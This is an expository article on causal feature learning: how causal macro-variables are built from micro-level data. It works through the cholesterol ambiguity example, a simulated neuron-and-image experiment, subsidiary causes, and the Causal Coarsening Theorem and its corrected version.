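# Learning causal variables from high-dimensional data instead of choosing them in advance

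## Why causal variables have to be chosen

Causal feature learning (CFL) is a framework for constructing causal variables from raw measurements. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed it at the California Institute of Technology from 2014 onwards. Given many images and a neuron's response to each, for example, a CFL algorithm sorts the images into a few groups by how the neuron responds, and each group becomes one value of a candidate cause. In most causal research, a scientist instead names the variables first (smoking and lung cancer, or a drug and a recovery rate) and then studies whether one causes the other.

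### Micro-variables and macro-variables

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own mass and velocity. For most purposes, we can ignore these details and use the temperature, a single number that depends only on the molecules' average kinetic energy. Each mass or velocity is a micro-variable, meaning a single low-level measurement, though the term can also refer to the full vector of these measurements. Temperature is a macro-variable, a function of the micro-variables that has the same value for many different micro-states.

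Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, adds examples from other sciences. El Niño, the recurrent warming of the Pacific, is a yes-or-no function of a map of sea temperatures, and its value is yes if a certain region is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal. "Contains a face" is a yes-or-no function of an image's pixels. Any such function f divides the micro-states into groups that do not overlap, with two states x₁ and x₂ in the same group exactly when f(x₁) = f(x₂). This division is called a partition, and each group is called a cell.

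"Micro" and "macro" are relative terms. *Encoding Causal Macrovariables* (2021) gives the example of temperature, which is a macro-variable to someone who studies molecules but a micro-variable in a climate model with hundreds of temperature readings. A system's micro-states can also be partitioned in more than one way. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume sorts the micro-states exactly as measuring temperature and entropy does, but other sets of measurements can produce finer partitions, or ones that cut across each other. Which partition is useful depends on the question. Chalupka remarks that an insect may have far more use for brightness, edges and motion than for the faces and objects that matter to people.

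### Causing, correlating and constituting

In the tradition that CFL belongs to, X causes Y if setting X from outside changes the probability of Y while the other relevant factors stay the same. The usual notation for setting X is do(X), so the condition is P(Y | do(X)) ≠ P(Y).

A barometer shows why the definition refers to setting a variable and not to seeing it. Low air pressure brings rain and also moves the needle. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, that it rains on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, and that the needle always follows the pressure. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect rain with probability 0.8, but someone who pushes the needle to "low" has learned nothing about the air and should expect rain at the ordinary rate, 0.45. To anyone who records only the needle and the rain, air pressure is a confounder, an unmeasured common cause that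 makes two things correlate without either causing the other. The needle can still cause something else. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) note in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that seeing the reading may well cause a person to pack an umbrella.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove confounding. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. A million more records would make the estimated correlation more precise, but they would not show whether a struggling student should work less. Answering that question requires an intervention, something close to one, or an expert who knows that aptitude affects both hours and grades.

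Macro-variables introduce constitution, a relation that is easy to mistake for causation. Chalupka and colleagues write that "Pixels do not *cause* the features of an image, they *constitute* them", in the way that atoms constitute a table. Suppose a horizontal bar in a black-and-white image is defined as a complete row of black pixels. Blackening a row always makes a bar appear, so the relation seems to pass the test above. But causation requires that someone could manipulate one thing at least partly independently of the other, which is why X does not cause 2X. Pixels do not cause the bar either, because nobody can add or remove it without changing pixels.

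Constitution also works in only one direction. Fixing every pixel determines whether the image contains a bar, but the presence of a bar doesn't determine its row or the rest of the image. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) makes the same point about neurons: exact spike times determine whether a population fires in a 30 Hz rhythm, but many different spike patterns count as such a rhythm. The paper therefore distinguishes a manipulation, which sets the micro-variables to one exact state, from an intervention, which sets a macro-variable to a value. The only way to intervene is through a manipulation that produces the value, so an experimenter who intervenes on a macro-variable always picks a micro-state, knowingly or not, and sometimes it matters which one.

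### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), work through a hypothetical case of this. Researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds. LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL (high-density lipoprotein) cholesterol prevents it. In the simplified model each kind is either low or high:

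| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk depends on the resulting levels of HDL and LDL. The risk is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

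Averaging hides this ambiguity in observational data. In the model, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so 44% have medium total cholesterol. About 61% of those people have heart disease, but that figure depends on how common the two combinations of HDL and LDL are in the population, and it does not predict the result of either treatment.

A randomized trial removes confounding, but it fails here too. A drug that brings patients to medium total cholesterol by raising HDL would give a risk of 0.1, and a drug that does it by raising LDL would give 0.8. If half the patients received each drug, the measured risk would be 0.45. Spirtes and Scheines stress that nothing in the trial would show that its result depended on the details of the treatment. They would prefer that the researcher report the whole range of possible effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying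 variables, or answer "can't tell".

Total cholesterol can also mislead algorithms that infer causal structure from correlations. In the model, HDL causes a second illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes a third, Disease 2. The two illnesses are independent, but each correlates with total cholesterol. Under the usual assumptions, that pattern implies that total cholesterol causes neither illness. But raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. An analysis that allows for ambiguous manipulations therefore has to conclude that it can't tell whether total cholesterol has an effect, rather than that it has none.

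A coarse variable can still be a good causal variable. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that both combinations that give medium total cholesterol carry a heart-disease risk of 0.3. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, whichever combination produces it. Its effect on Disease 1 remains ambiguous because only HDL affects that disease. Whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable therefore depends on the effect being studied. CFL accordingly requires every micro-state in a cell of a causal macro-variable to have the same effect on the outcome under study, though that effect may be probabilistic.

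This requirement may rarely hold, because two probabilities have to be exactly equal. Causal inference commonly assumes that such coincidences do not happen (the "faithfulness" assumption), and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to admit their second example. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) concede that, under a strict reading of their own definitions, the conditions for a non-trivial macro-variable almost never hold. They reply that any science that uses macro-variables already presupposes that the conditions hold approximately. That seems right as a description of scientific practice, but it does not show that a particular variable comes close enough to meeting them.

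### Methods that start from given variables

Causal inference has two main families of methods. Graphical models represent each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow, and researchers use them to work out which arrows exist or what an intervention would do. The potential-outcomes approach compares the outcome a person would have with a treatment to the outcome they would have without it. As Chalupka and colleagues observe, both presuppose a set of well-defined variables. Lange and Kording list a similar requirement among the core assumptions of structural causal models, the equations behind many causal graphs. They say that all the relevant variables must have a known meaning and have been measured. A table of ages, doses and blood pressures meets this requirement, but an image's pixels don't, because the pixel in row 40 and column 12 may show part of an eye in one image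 and part of a tree in the next.

The assumption can fail in less obvious places than raw images. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives the example of functional brain imaging, which measures thousands of tiny regions. Researchers cluster these into larger regions and study the causal relations among the clusters. A cluster that combines regions with different functions is a mixture, like total cholesterol. Spirtes raises the same worry about personality traits such as extraversion, which may be mixtures of several traits. He also argues that redescribing a system in an equivalent but "wrong" set of variables can make causal inference much harder, so the choice of variables can matter even when no information is lost.

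Researchers mostly choose these variables by hand, based on prior knowledge, according to *Causal Feature Learning*, Schmidt Academy's project page for a software version of the method.

### Naming features first or last

In a hypothesis-driven experiment, a neuroscientist who wants to know what a neuron responds to starts with a hunch, such as that the neuron prefers pictures of people. She prepares images that vary in pose and in how much of the body is visible, records the responses, revises the hunch and prepares more images. In Chalupka's illustration, she concludes that the neuron responds to female faces. The CFL papers cite a real experiment like this from 2011, in which Rutishauser and colleagues analysed recordings from electrodes in the human amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Patients looked at whole faces, partly hidden faces and single regions such as an eye or the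 mouth, and the researchers sorted the neurons by whether they were selective for full faces. Such an experiment can compare the features its designers thought of, but it is much less useful if the neurons respond to something that does not match any of them.

Chalupka and colleagues propose naming the variables last. The experimenter presents a broad range of stimuli and records the response of the whole neural population. An algorithm then groups the stimuli by the responses that follow them, and the responses by the stimuli that produce them. Researchers look at the groups only after this step, to try to say what the members of each have in common.

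Chalupka and colleagues describe this procedure as "less biased", which is fair, but it is not free of bias. Someone still decides where to put the electrodes and what counts as a broad range of stimuli, and no algorithm can discover a preference for faces from images without faces. The researchers acknowledge that they could design an ideal set of images for their own simulated demonstration only because they already knew which features mattered.

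The procedure also differs from feature selection, a familiar machine learning technique. Feature selection starts from a list of candidate variables and keeps the best of them by some criterion, which may be a causal one. If the list contains total cholesterol but not LDL, selection can keep or drop total cholesterol but cannot split it. Feature learning, in Chalupka and colleagues' sense, searches all the macro-variables that could be constructed from the micro-variables. A black-and-white image of two by two pixels has 16 possible states, which can be divided into two groups in 32,767 ways. For an image of three by three pixels, the number of ways is above 10¹⁵³. A list drawn up in advance can cover only a tiny fraction of that many divisions, and no computer can check them one by one, so feature learning needs a rule for finding the right division from the data.

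### From computational mechanics to CFL

The rule came from computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and structure from physics. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017), the theory grew out of efforts in the 1970s and early 1980s to explain weak fluid turbulence by reconstructing its dynamics from series of measurements, and out of later attempts to estimate equations of motion directly from such data.

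The central concept of computational mechanics is the causal state, which Crutchfield and Young introduced in 1989. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. All histories of fair coin tosses belong to one state, because past tosses don't change the probabilities of future ones. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has two states, one for histories that end in 0 and one for histories that end in 1, because the last symbol is enough to predict the rest. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proved that no other grouping of histories predicts better, and that every other grouping that predicts as well is more complex.

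If images replace histories and a neuron's responses replace futures, the rule sorts images by what they predict. Chalupka acknowledges that CFL's starting definition is equivalent to one in Shalizi's 2001 dissertation. But causal states, despite their name, concern prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense", namely David Hume's, in which one class of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Their rule would group barometer readings by the weather that tends to follow, and the groups would be the same whether or not moving the needle changed the weather. To account for causation, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt allowed for hidden common causes and distinguished the probabilities after a manipulation from those under observation alone.

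*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015) covers the case in which the researcher already knows the effect (whether a neuron fires) and has to learn only the cause from the pixels. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* removed that restriction in 2016, letting an algorithm learn cause and effect together. Later that year, Chalupka and colleagues moved from simulated neurons to 36 years of wind and sea-temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific, and recovered El Niño as one state of a macro-variable without telling the algorithm when past El Niños had occurred. In his 2017 thesis, Chalupka brought the work together and described it as, to his knowledge, the first attempt to construct meaningful causal variables from scratch within the framework of causal graphical models.

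## How a macro-level cause and effect are defined

CFL's definitions are easiest to follow in a system whose designers know exactly how it works, such as the one Chalupka and colleagues built for their 2016 paper, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*.

### The simulated experiment

Their system is a population of 100 simulated neurons that respond to images. The neurons follow equations that Izhikevich published in 2003 to reproduce the behaviour of human cortical neurons. Each image contains a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, plus random pixel noise. The bars' positions vary from image to image.

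The researchers wrote two causal rules for half of the neurons, the "top" population. If the image contains a horizontal bar, these neurons fire together in a single pulse with probability 0.8. If it contains a vertical bar, they synchronize in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The two rules operate independently, so an image with both bars can produce a pulse, a rhythm, both or neither. In his thesis, Chalupka sets the delay between image and response at about 100 milliseconds. One passage in the paper, which the thesis repeats, swaps the two bars, but the figures in both pair the horizontal bar with the pulse.

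The image has no effect on the remaining neurons, the "bottom" population. Half the time they show only their own noisy activity, and half the time they fire in a rhythm. They represent a common nuisance in real recordings: some electrodes might be in a part of the brain that has nothing to do with vision, or the animal's hunger might be driving the cells.

Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, and one recording for each image. They smoothed the recordings with a 10-millisecond moving average and shuffled the order of the neurons, because a neuroscientist would not know in advance how to order them. After the shuffle, the kinds of recording are hard to tell apart by eye.

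An algorithm that grouped the recordings by overall similarity would also produce the wrong groups. The rhythm in the bottom population is prominent in the data, so the algorithm would split each true group in two according to an event unrelated to the image. CFL's definitions avoid this because they group recordings by how they depend on the image, regardless of how they look.

### Seeing an image and setting one

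In the general model, an input I causes an output J. In the experiment, I is the whole image and J is the whole recording. Each is a micro-variable with a finite but potentially enormous number of states. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of 100 by 100 pixel colour images with 32 bits per pixel, of which there are about 10⁹⁶³³⁰. A hidden variable H can influence both I and J, which makes it a confounder. The input and the output also have their own sources of noise, such as the random pixels and the activity of the bottom neurons.

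In their 2015 paper, Chalupka and colleagues keep the direction of causation clear by assuming that the output occurs after the input and that nothing in the input represents the output. A neuron's response therefore cannot cause features of the image that came before it. The model does not cover cyclic systems, in which the output feeds back into the input, and Chalupka lists these among the open problems in his thesis.

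The model gives every combination of image and recording the probability

P(J, I) = Σₕ P(J | I, h) P(I | h) P(h),

where h runs over all the states of H. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The hidden variable takes some state, that state makes some images more likely than others, and the image and the hidden state together determine how likely each recording is.

When an experimenter sets the image, the middle step drops out. The manipulation man(i) puts image i in front of the neurons whatever the state of H, and without changing that state. The probabilities of the recordings are then

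P(J | man(i)) = Σₕ P(J | i, h) P(h).

Someone who only sees image i has to replace P(h) with P(h | i), because the image is evidence about the hidden variable. The two calculations agree if there is no confounder, as in the simulated experiment.

They can disagree greatly when there is one. In an example from the 2015 paper, the output is whether a single neuron fires. A fair coin determines whether, say, there is a tree nearby. If there is, the image contains a vertical bar, and the neuron is also more likely to fire because the tree affects it by some route other than the image. A second fair coin determines whether the image contains a horizontal bar, which does affect the neuron through the image. With a tree nearby, the neuron fires with probability 1 if the image has a horizontal bar and 1/3 if it does not. Without a tree, the probabilities are 2/3 and 0.

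Someone who sees an image with only a vertical bar can infer that there is a tree, and should expect the neuron to fire with probability 1/3. An experimenter who sets the same image learns nothing about the tree, which is still there with probability 1/2. She should expect the neuron to fire with probability ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 0 = 1/6. The same reasoning gives the other values:

| Image | Probability of firing if someone sees it | Probability of firing if someone sets it |
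|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Among images that people only observe, the probability of firing is higher by 1/3 when the image has a vertical bar. But an experimenter who adds a vertical bar to an image doesn't change that probability, because adding the bar doesn't add a tree to the scene. The middle column divides the images into four groups, which form the observational partition. The last column divides them into only two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

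### Grouping images and recordings

CFL defines causes and effects by what happens when someone sets the input. Two images i₁ and i₂ belong to the same cell of the causal partition exactly when

P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every recording j.

The recordings have a causal partition of their own, in which two recordings j₁ and j₂ share a cell exactly when

P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every image i.

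Two images share a value of the macro-level cause if they have the same effects, and two recordings share a value of the macro-level effect if they are equally likely after any given image.

Chalupka and colleagues define the fundamental cause, C, as a variable with one value for each cell of images, and the fundamental effect, E, as a variable with one value for each cell of recordings. The names of the values are arbitrary, and only which micro-states share a value matters. If every image had a different effect, each cell would contain a single image and C would be no simpler than the pixels. C and E count as macro-variables only when their cells contain more than one micro-state.

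In the simulated experiment, C has four values, one for each combination of bars. E also has four values, for the combinations of pulse and rhythm in the top population. The causal relation between them fits in a small table of P(E | do(C)):

| Image | Pulse and rhythm | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bars | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
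| Vertical bar only | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No bars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules are independent, so for both bars the probability of a pulse together with a rhythm is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A pulse alone has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, as does a rhythm alone, and the probability of neither is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The table leaves out the position of the bars, the noise in the pixels, the exact spike times and the behaviour of the bottom neurons.

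To perform the intervention do(C = c), an experimenter picks any image i with C(i) = c and performs man(i). For example, she can set C to "horizontal bar only" by showing a bar in the third row or the seventieth, with any pattern of noise. These images are in the same cell because they have the same effect, so her choice does not change the probabilities in the table. Total cholesterol is different, because two ways of setting it to the same value can have different effects.

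Despite its name, the fundamental cause depends on what the experimenter measures. If she had recorded only the bottom neurons, every image would have had the same effect, so all the images would have formed a single cell and C would have had one value. If her equipment could have detected a pulse but not a rhythm, C would have had two values, "horizontal bar" and "no horizontal bar". In a similar example Chalupka gives from climate data, the right way to group Pacific wind patterns would change if the outcome were average US income instead of sea temperature.

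### The sufficiency theorem

Chalupka and colleagues call C and E "fundamental" because they prove, in a two-part theorem, that C and E are the coarsest description of the system that keeps all the information about P(J | man(i)). A finer partition adds no causal information.

The part about E relies on a standard idea from statistics. Suppose someone wants to estimate a coin's bias from 100 tosses. She needs only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses provides no further information about the bias. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It is minimal if simplifying it further would lose information, as noting only whether most tosses were heads would. In the theorem, the recording corresponds to the tosses, the image to the bias, and E to the number of heads.

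The same idea doesn't work directly for C. A statistic summarizes random data, but the experimenter chooses the images, and her choices have no probabilities unless someone assumes how often she picks each image. The researchers follow Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal graphs, and don't assume this. Instead, the second part of the theorem, as Chalupka gives it, covers C and E together. Anyone who knows the partitions and the table can recover P(j | man(i)) for every image i and recording j. They find the cell each belongs to, look up the probability in the table, and divide it equally among all the recordings in the recording's cell.

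In the simulated experiment, other partitions would work less well. Dividing "horizontal bar only" by the bar's vertical position would produce extra values of C with identical rows in the table. Merging "horizontal bar only" with "both bars" would make interventions ambiguous, since the probability of a rhythm would be 0 for some images in the merged cell and 0.8 for others. Merging "pulse only" with "pulse and rhythm" would create no ambiguity, but the table would no longer contain the probability of a rhythm.

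The definition of the output cells is stricter than the example needs. Suppose two recordings both contain a pulse without a rhythm in the top population but differ in the activity of the bottom neurons. After an image with only a horizontal bar, the first recording has probability 0.002 and the second 0.001. After an image with both bars, the probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.0002, and after any other image they are 0. The first recording is always twice as likely as the second when either can occur, so which of the two occurs provides no information about the image. The definition still puts them in different cells because it requires equal probabilities.

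A minimal sufficient statistic would merge these two recordings, because it requires only that their probabilities stay in the same proportion. E is therefore always sufficient, but it is minimal only if no two of its cells stand in a fixed proportion like this. The four values of E in the table are correct under the proportional rule. They would be correct under the literal definition only if every possible pattern of activity in the bottom neurons were also equally likely, which is implausible for a population that alternates between noise and rhythm. Using the proportional rule fixes this easily, but recovering the exact probability of a recording then also requires knowing how common it is within its cell. The learning procedure in Chalupka's thesis does something similar, rescaling the probabilities for groups of outputs before comparing them.

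### Simpler causes within the fundamental cause

A neuroscientist may not want all the information in the fundamental cause and effect. She might care only about the pulse because other researchers have found something like it in another brain region or another animal. She would then want to ignore the rhythm by merging some values of E, and ask what causes the pulse.

Chalupka and colleagues call the resulting variables subsidiary. A subsidiary cause C̄ and its subsidiary effect Ē are strict coarsenings of C and E, meaning that each merges at least two values of the original variable. They have to meet two conditions:

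- If C̄ merges several values of C, setting any of those values has to give the same probabilities for Ē.
- Different values of C̄ have to give different probabilities for Ē.

"Horizontal bar present" is a subsidiary cause of "pulse present". Merging the columns of the table that contain a pulse shows this. After an image with only a horizontal bar, the probability of a pulse is 0.8. After an image with both bars, it is 0.64 + 0.16, which is also 0.8. Without a horizontal bar, the probability is 0, whether or not the image has a vertical bar. The same calculation shows that "vertical bar present" is a subsidiary cause of "rhythm present".

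"Vertical bar present" is not a subsidiary cause of the pulse. If an experimenter shows an image with a vertical bar, the probability of a pulse is 0.8 when the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 when it doesn't, so showing a vertical bar has no definite effect on the pulse. Removing the vertical bar is just as ambiguous. Chalupka calls this an ambiguous manipulation, the term Spirtes and Scheines used for manipulating total cholesterol.

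Averaging over many images would hide the ambiguity. In the researchers' 10,000 images, where every combination of bars is equally common, a pulse should follow about 40% of the images with a vertical bar and 40% of those without one. Suppose instead that a horizontal bar appeared in three-quarters of the images with a vertical bar and one-quarter of those without. The rates would then be 60% and 20%, and the vertical bar would look like a strong cause of the pulse. This could happen even if the experimenter had set every image herself and there were no hidden variable.

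This problem would not arise in an ordinary causal graph with a separate variable for each bar. Setting the vertical bar would leave the horizontal bar unchanged, so the probability of a pulse would stay the same. Under CFL's definition, the vertical bar is also not a cause of the pulse, but for a different reason. CFL's interventions replace the whole image with some member of a cell, and the cell "vertical bar present" contains images with and without a horizontal bar. CFL cannot hold the horizontal bar constant until it has identified that bar as a variable.

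The requirement that different values have different effects rules out needless detail. An answer to "what causes the pulse?" should not distinguish a horizontal bar that appears alone from one that appears with a vertical bar, because a pulse is equally likely in both cases.

To find all the subsidiary causes, Chalupka tries every way of merging the values of E. For each one, he computes the new probabilities after each value of C, then merges the values of C that give the same probabilities. This works for small tables, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Four values of E can be merged in 13 ways that leave at least two values, and ten values in more than 115,000.

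In the simulated experiment, 10 of the 13 ways produce a cause with fewer than four values, so there are many more subsidiary causes than the two that the researchers highlight. Some are fairly natural, such as "both bars present", which causes "pulse and rhythm". Others depend on a coincidence in the numbers. For example, the number of bars in the image is a subsidiary cause of whether the top neurons respond at all, but only because the two bars happen to be equally effective. The probability of a response is 0 with no bars, 0.8 with either bar alone and 0.96 with both. If a vertical bar produced a rhythm with probability 0.7, the probability of a response to a single bar would be 0.8 or 0.7 depending on which bar it was, and the number of bars would no longer be a subsidiary cause. The horizontal bar would still be a subsidiary cause of the pulse.

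### Causes that do not interact

Combining "horizontal bar present or absent" with "vertical bar present or absent" recovers all four values of C, which the number of bars alone cannot do. Similarly, combining the pulse with the rhythm recovers all four values of E. Formally, each combination is the product of two partitions, which is the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction in either. Chalupka writes these products as C = C₁ ⊗ C₂ and E = E₁ ⊗ E₂.

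The effects of the two bars also combine in the simplest possible way. Subsidiary causes are non-interacting if the probability of each combination of effects is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(e₁ and e₂ | do(c₁ and c₂)) = P(e₁ | do(c₁)) × P(e₂ | do(c₂)).

The two bars satisfy this equation, since their row in the table came from multiplying 0.8 and 0.2. But two subsidiary causes can also interact. For example, the top neurons might respond to an image with both bars only when the animal is paying attention, which it does 80% of the time, and then always produce both a pulse and a rhythm. With both bars, the probability of a pulse and a rhythm together would be 0.8, and the probability of neither would be 0.2. The probability of a pulse would still be 0.8 whenever there was a horizontal bar, and the probability of a rhythm would still be 0.8 whenever there was a vertical bar,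 so each bar would remain a subsidiary cause of its own response. But the bars would interact, because the product rule gives 0.64 for the two responses together, not 0.8.

Subsidiary causes are common in the simulated experiment because the researchers built it from two simple rules. Chalupka notes that almost all systems have none, because merging two values of C requires probabilities to be exactly equal. If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of such an equality would be zero.

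Causes are non-interacting only if the probabilities in the table satisfy many equalities at once. A table with four causes and four effects generally has 12 free numbers, three per row, because each row must add up to 1. With two non-interacting causes that have two values each, four numbers determine the whole table: the probability of a pulse with and without a horizontal bar, and the probability of a rhythm with and without a vertical bar. Chalupka argues that a pattern like this strongly indicates independent physical mechanisms.

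The argument is reasonable as long as the scientist relies on non-interaction, not just on the existence of a subsidiary cause. The number of bars is also a subsidiary cause, but no mechanism in the simulation counts bars. A real experiment also yields only estimates of the probabilities. With 2,500 images of each kind, an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.008. If a vertical bar changed the probability of a pulse from 0.80 to 0.79, the researchers would probably not notice, and they would treat two weakly interacting mechanisms as independent.

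## How observational data reduces the experiments needed

Learning a causal partition directly from its definition requires experiments. These are easy to run in a simulation, difficult with a patient who has electrodes in the amygdala, and impossible with the winds over the Pacific. Observational data, which records what happens without intervention, is usually easier to collect and more plentiful. It can't reveal the causal partition on its own, but Chalupka and colleagues found a way to use it so that only a small number of experiments are needed.

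### The observational partition and the spurious correlate

Let T be a behaviour that either occurs (T = 1) or does not (T = 0), such as a neuron firing. Two images i₁ and i₂ belong to the same cell of the observational partition exactly when

P(T | i₁) = P(T | i₂).

This is the same as the definition of the causal partition, except that the images are observed rather than set by intervention. An ordinary image classifier learns something close to this observational version, because it groups images by what they predict, regardless of why they predict it.

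An invented example, with the same structure as the one about the tree but rounder numbers, shows how the two partitions relate. A fair coin H adds a vertical bar to the image when it lands heads (H = 1), and it also makes T more likely by a route that bypasses the image. A second fair coin decides whether the image has a horizontal bar. The probability of the behaviour is

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5h + 0.3H,

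where h is 1 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. As in the tree example, someone who sees a vertical bar adds the full 0.3, but someone who sets the image always adds 0.15, the average over both states of H.

| Image | P(T = 1) if someone sees it | P(T = 1) if someone sets it |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
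| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Each of the two causal cells contains two observational cells, which differ only in whether a vertical bar is present. Chalupka and colleagues define the spurious correlate, S, as the variable that distinguishes the observational cells within a causal cell. In this example, C is the presence of a horizontal bar and S is the presence of a vertical bar.

To define S in general, the researchers number the observational cells inside each causal cell and let S be that number. The numbering is arbitrary, so S need not match the feature a person would pick. In the example, someone could assign 1 to the cells with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and 2 to the other two. S would then record whether the image has exactly one bar.

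C and S together predict T as well as the whole image does. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that any other variable that predicts T equally well has at least as much entropy as C and S together, which roughly means it takes at least as many bits to record.

Part of the spurious correlation can remain in C, so S doesn't always capture all of it. In the researchers' example, an image can only be all black or all white. Suppose that the image is white with probability 0.8 when H = 1 and 0.2 when H = 0, and that whiteness replaces the horizontal bar in the formula above. T follows 84% of the white images that people see and 16% of the black ones, a difference of 0.68. Setting the image to white instead of black raises the probability of T by only 0.5. Both partitions have the same two cells, so S makes no further distinctions, and the extra 0.18 stays in the correlation between C and T. A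 researcher who has found the right causal partition therefore still can't read the size of an effect from observational data.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, all the images in an observational cell have the same effect. A researcher who knows the four observational cells can therefore obtain the causal partition by merging some of them, without splitting any. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is such a coarsening of the observational partition for almost all distributions.

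"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line has zero area. Exceptions exist, but a distribution picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one.

We can find the exceptions in the example by replacing 0.5 and 0.3 in the formula with weights a for the horizontal bar and b for H, where a is not zero. The observed probabilities are then 0.1, 0.1 + b, 0.1 + a and 0.1 + a + b. An image with a horizontal bar can share an observed probability with an image without one only if a = b or a = −b. Each equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights.

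Suppose both weights are 0.4. Someone who sees an image with only a vertical bar or only a horizontal bar should expect T with probability 0.5. But setting the image to the one with the vertical bar gives T a probability of 0.3, and setting it to the one with the horizontal bar gives 0.7. The two images are in the same observational cell but have different effects, so merging cells can't produce the causal partition.

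Chalupka and colleagues give counterexamples with three possible images. In one, the observational partition is strictly coarser than the causal one, so confounding completely hides a causal difference. Similarly, if a drug raised patients' chances of recovery by exactly as much as severe illness lowered them, and doctors gave it only to the sickest patients, recorded recovery rates would be the same with and without the drug.

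The general proof also works by showing that exceptions have to satisfy an equation. For any image i, the observed probability is

P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(i | h) P(h) / Σₕ P(i | h) P(h).

If two images have different effects but share an observational cell, their fractions must be equal. Multiplying out the denominators turns this condition into a polynomial equation in the underlying probabilities. By a lemma Okamoto proved in 1973, the solutions of a polynomial equation have measure zero unless every point is a solution. The proof therefore needs only one set of probabilities for which the equation fails.

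Making the confounding negligible gives a distribution in which two images with different effects also have different observed probabilities of T. Because their effects differ, there must be some state of the hidden variable H in which the images give T different probabilities. Suppose H is almost always in that state and both images can occur there. Seeing an image then gives almost no information about H, so the observed probabilities differ as the effects do. Since there are finitely many images, there are finitely many pairs, and the exceptions for all the pairs together still have measure zero.

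Chalupka and colleagues adapted this strategy from Meek, who showed in 1995 that almost all distributions compatible with a causal graph are faithful to it. Faithfulness means that two variables are independent only if the graph's structure implies it. The drug example violates both faithfulness and the conclusion of the Causal Coarsening Theorem because the drug causes recovery without being correlated with it.

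### The error in the first version

The statement of the theorem has changed since 2015. In the first version, the researchers fix the observational partition and claim that almost all distributions that produce it have a causal partition that coarsens it. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues extended the claim to systems in which the output is also a micro-variable, fixing the observational partitions of both the input and the output. In his thesis, Chalupka corrects an error that Jiji Zhang pointed out in an earlier version, and the corrected theorem holds different things fixed.

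The example shows one way the first version fails. Suppose the observational partition puts images with only a vertical bar in the same cell as images with only a horizontal bar. Holding that partition fixed requires a = b. Every system in which the horizontal bar has any effect is then an exception, and that includes nearly all systems. In general, requiring two images to share an observational cell imposes one equation on the probabilities, but that equation does not imply that their effects are equal. The proof fails at the same point because its polynomial equation now holds for every distribution under consideration, so the lemma no longer applies.

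Without the restriction, the theorem would still be true, but it would not reduce the number of experiments needed. Almost all distributions give every image a different observed probability, so each observational cell would contain a single image. Any partition is a coarsening of this partition into single images, so a researcher would still have to run a separate experiment on every image.

Chalupka's corrected version holds two partitions fixed. One is the causal partition. The other is the confounding partition, which puts two images in the same cell if every state of H makes them equally likely:

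P(i₁ | h) = P(i₂ | h) for every h.

Among distributions with a given causal partition and confounding partition, those whose causal partition does not coarsen the observational one have measure zero. This version allows large observational cells. Two images must have the same observed probability if, in every hidden state, they have the same effect and are equally likely, as with images that differ only in the position of a vertical bar. Images with different effects can share an observational cell only through a numerical coincidence, such as a = b.

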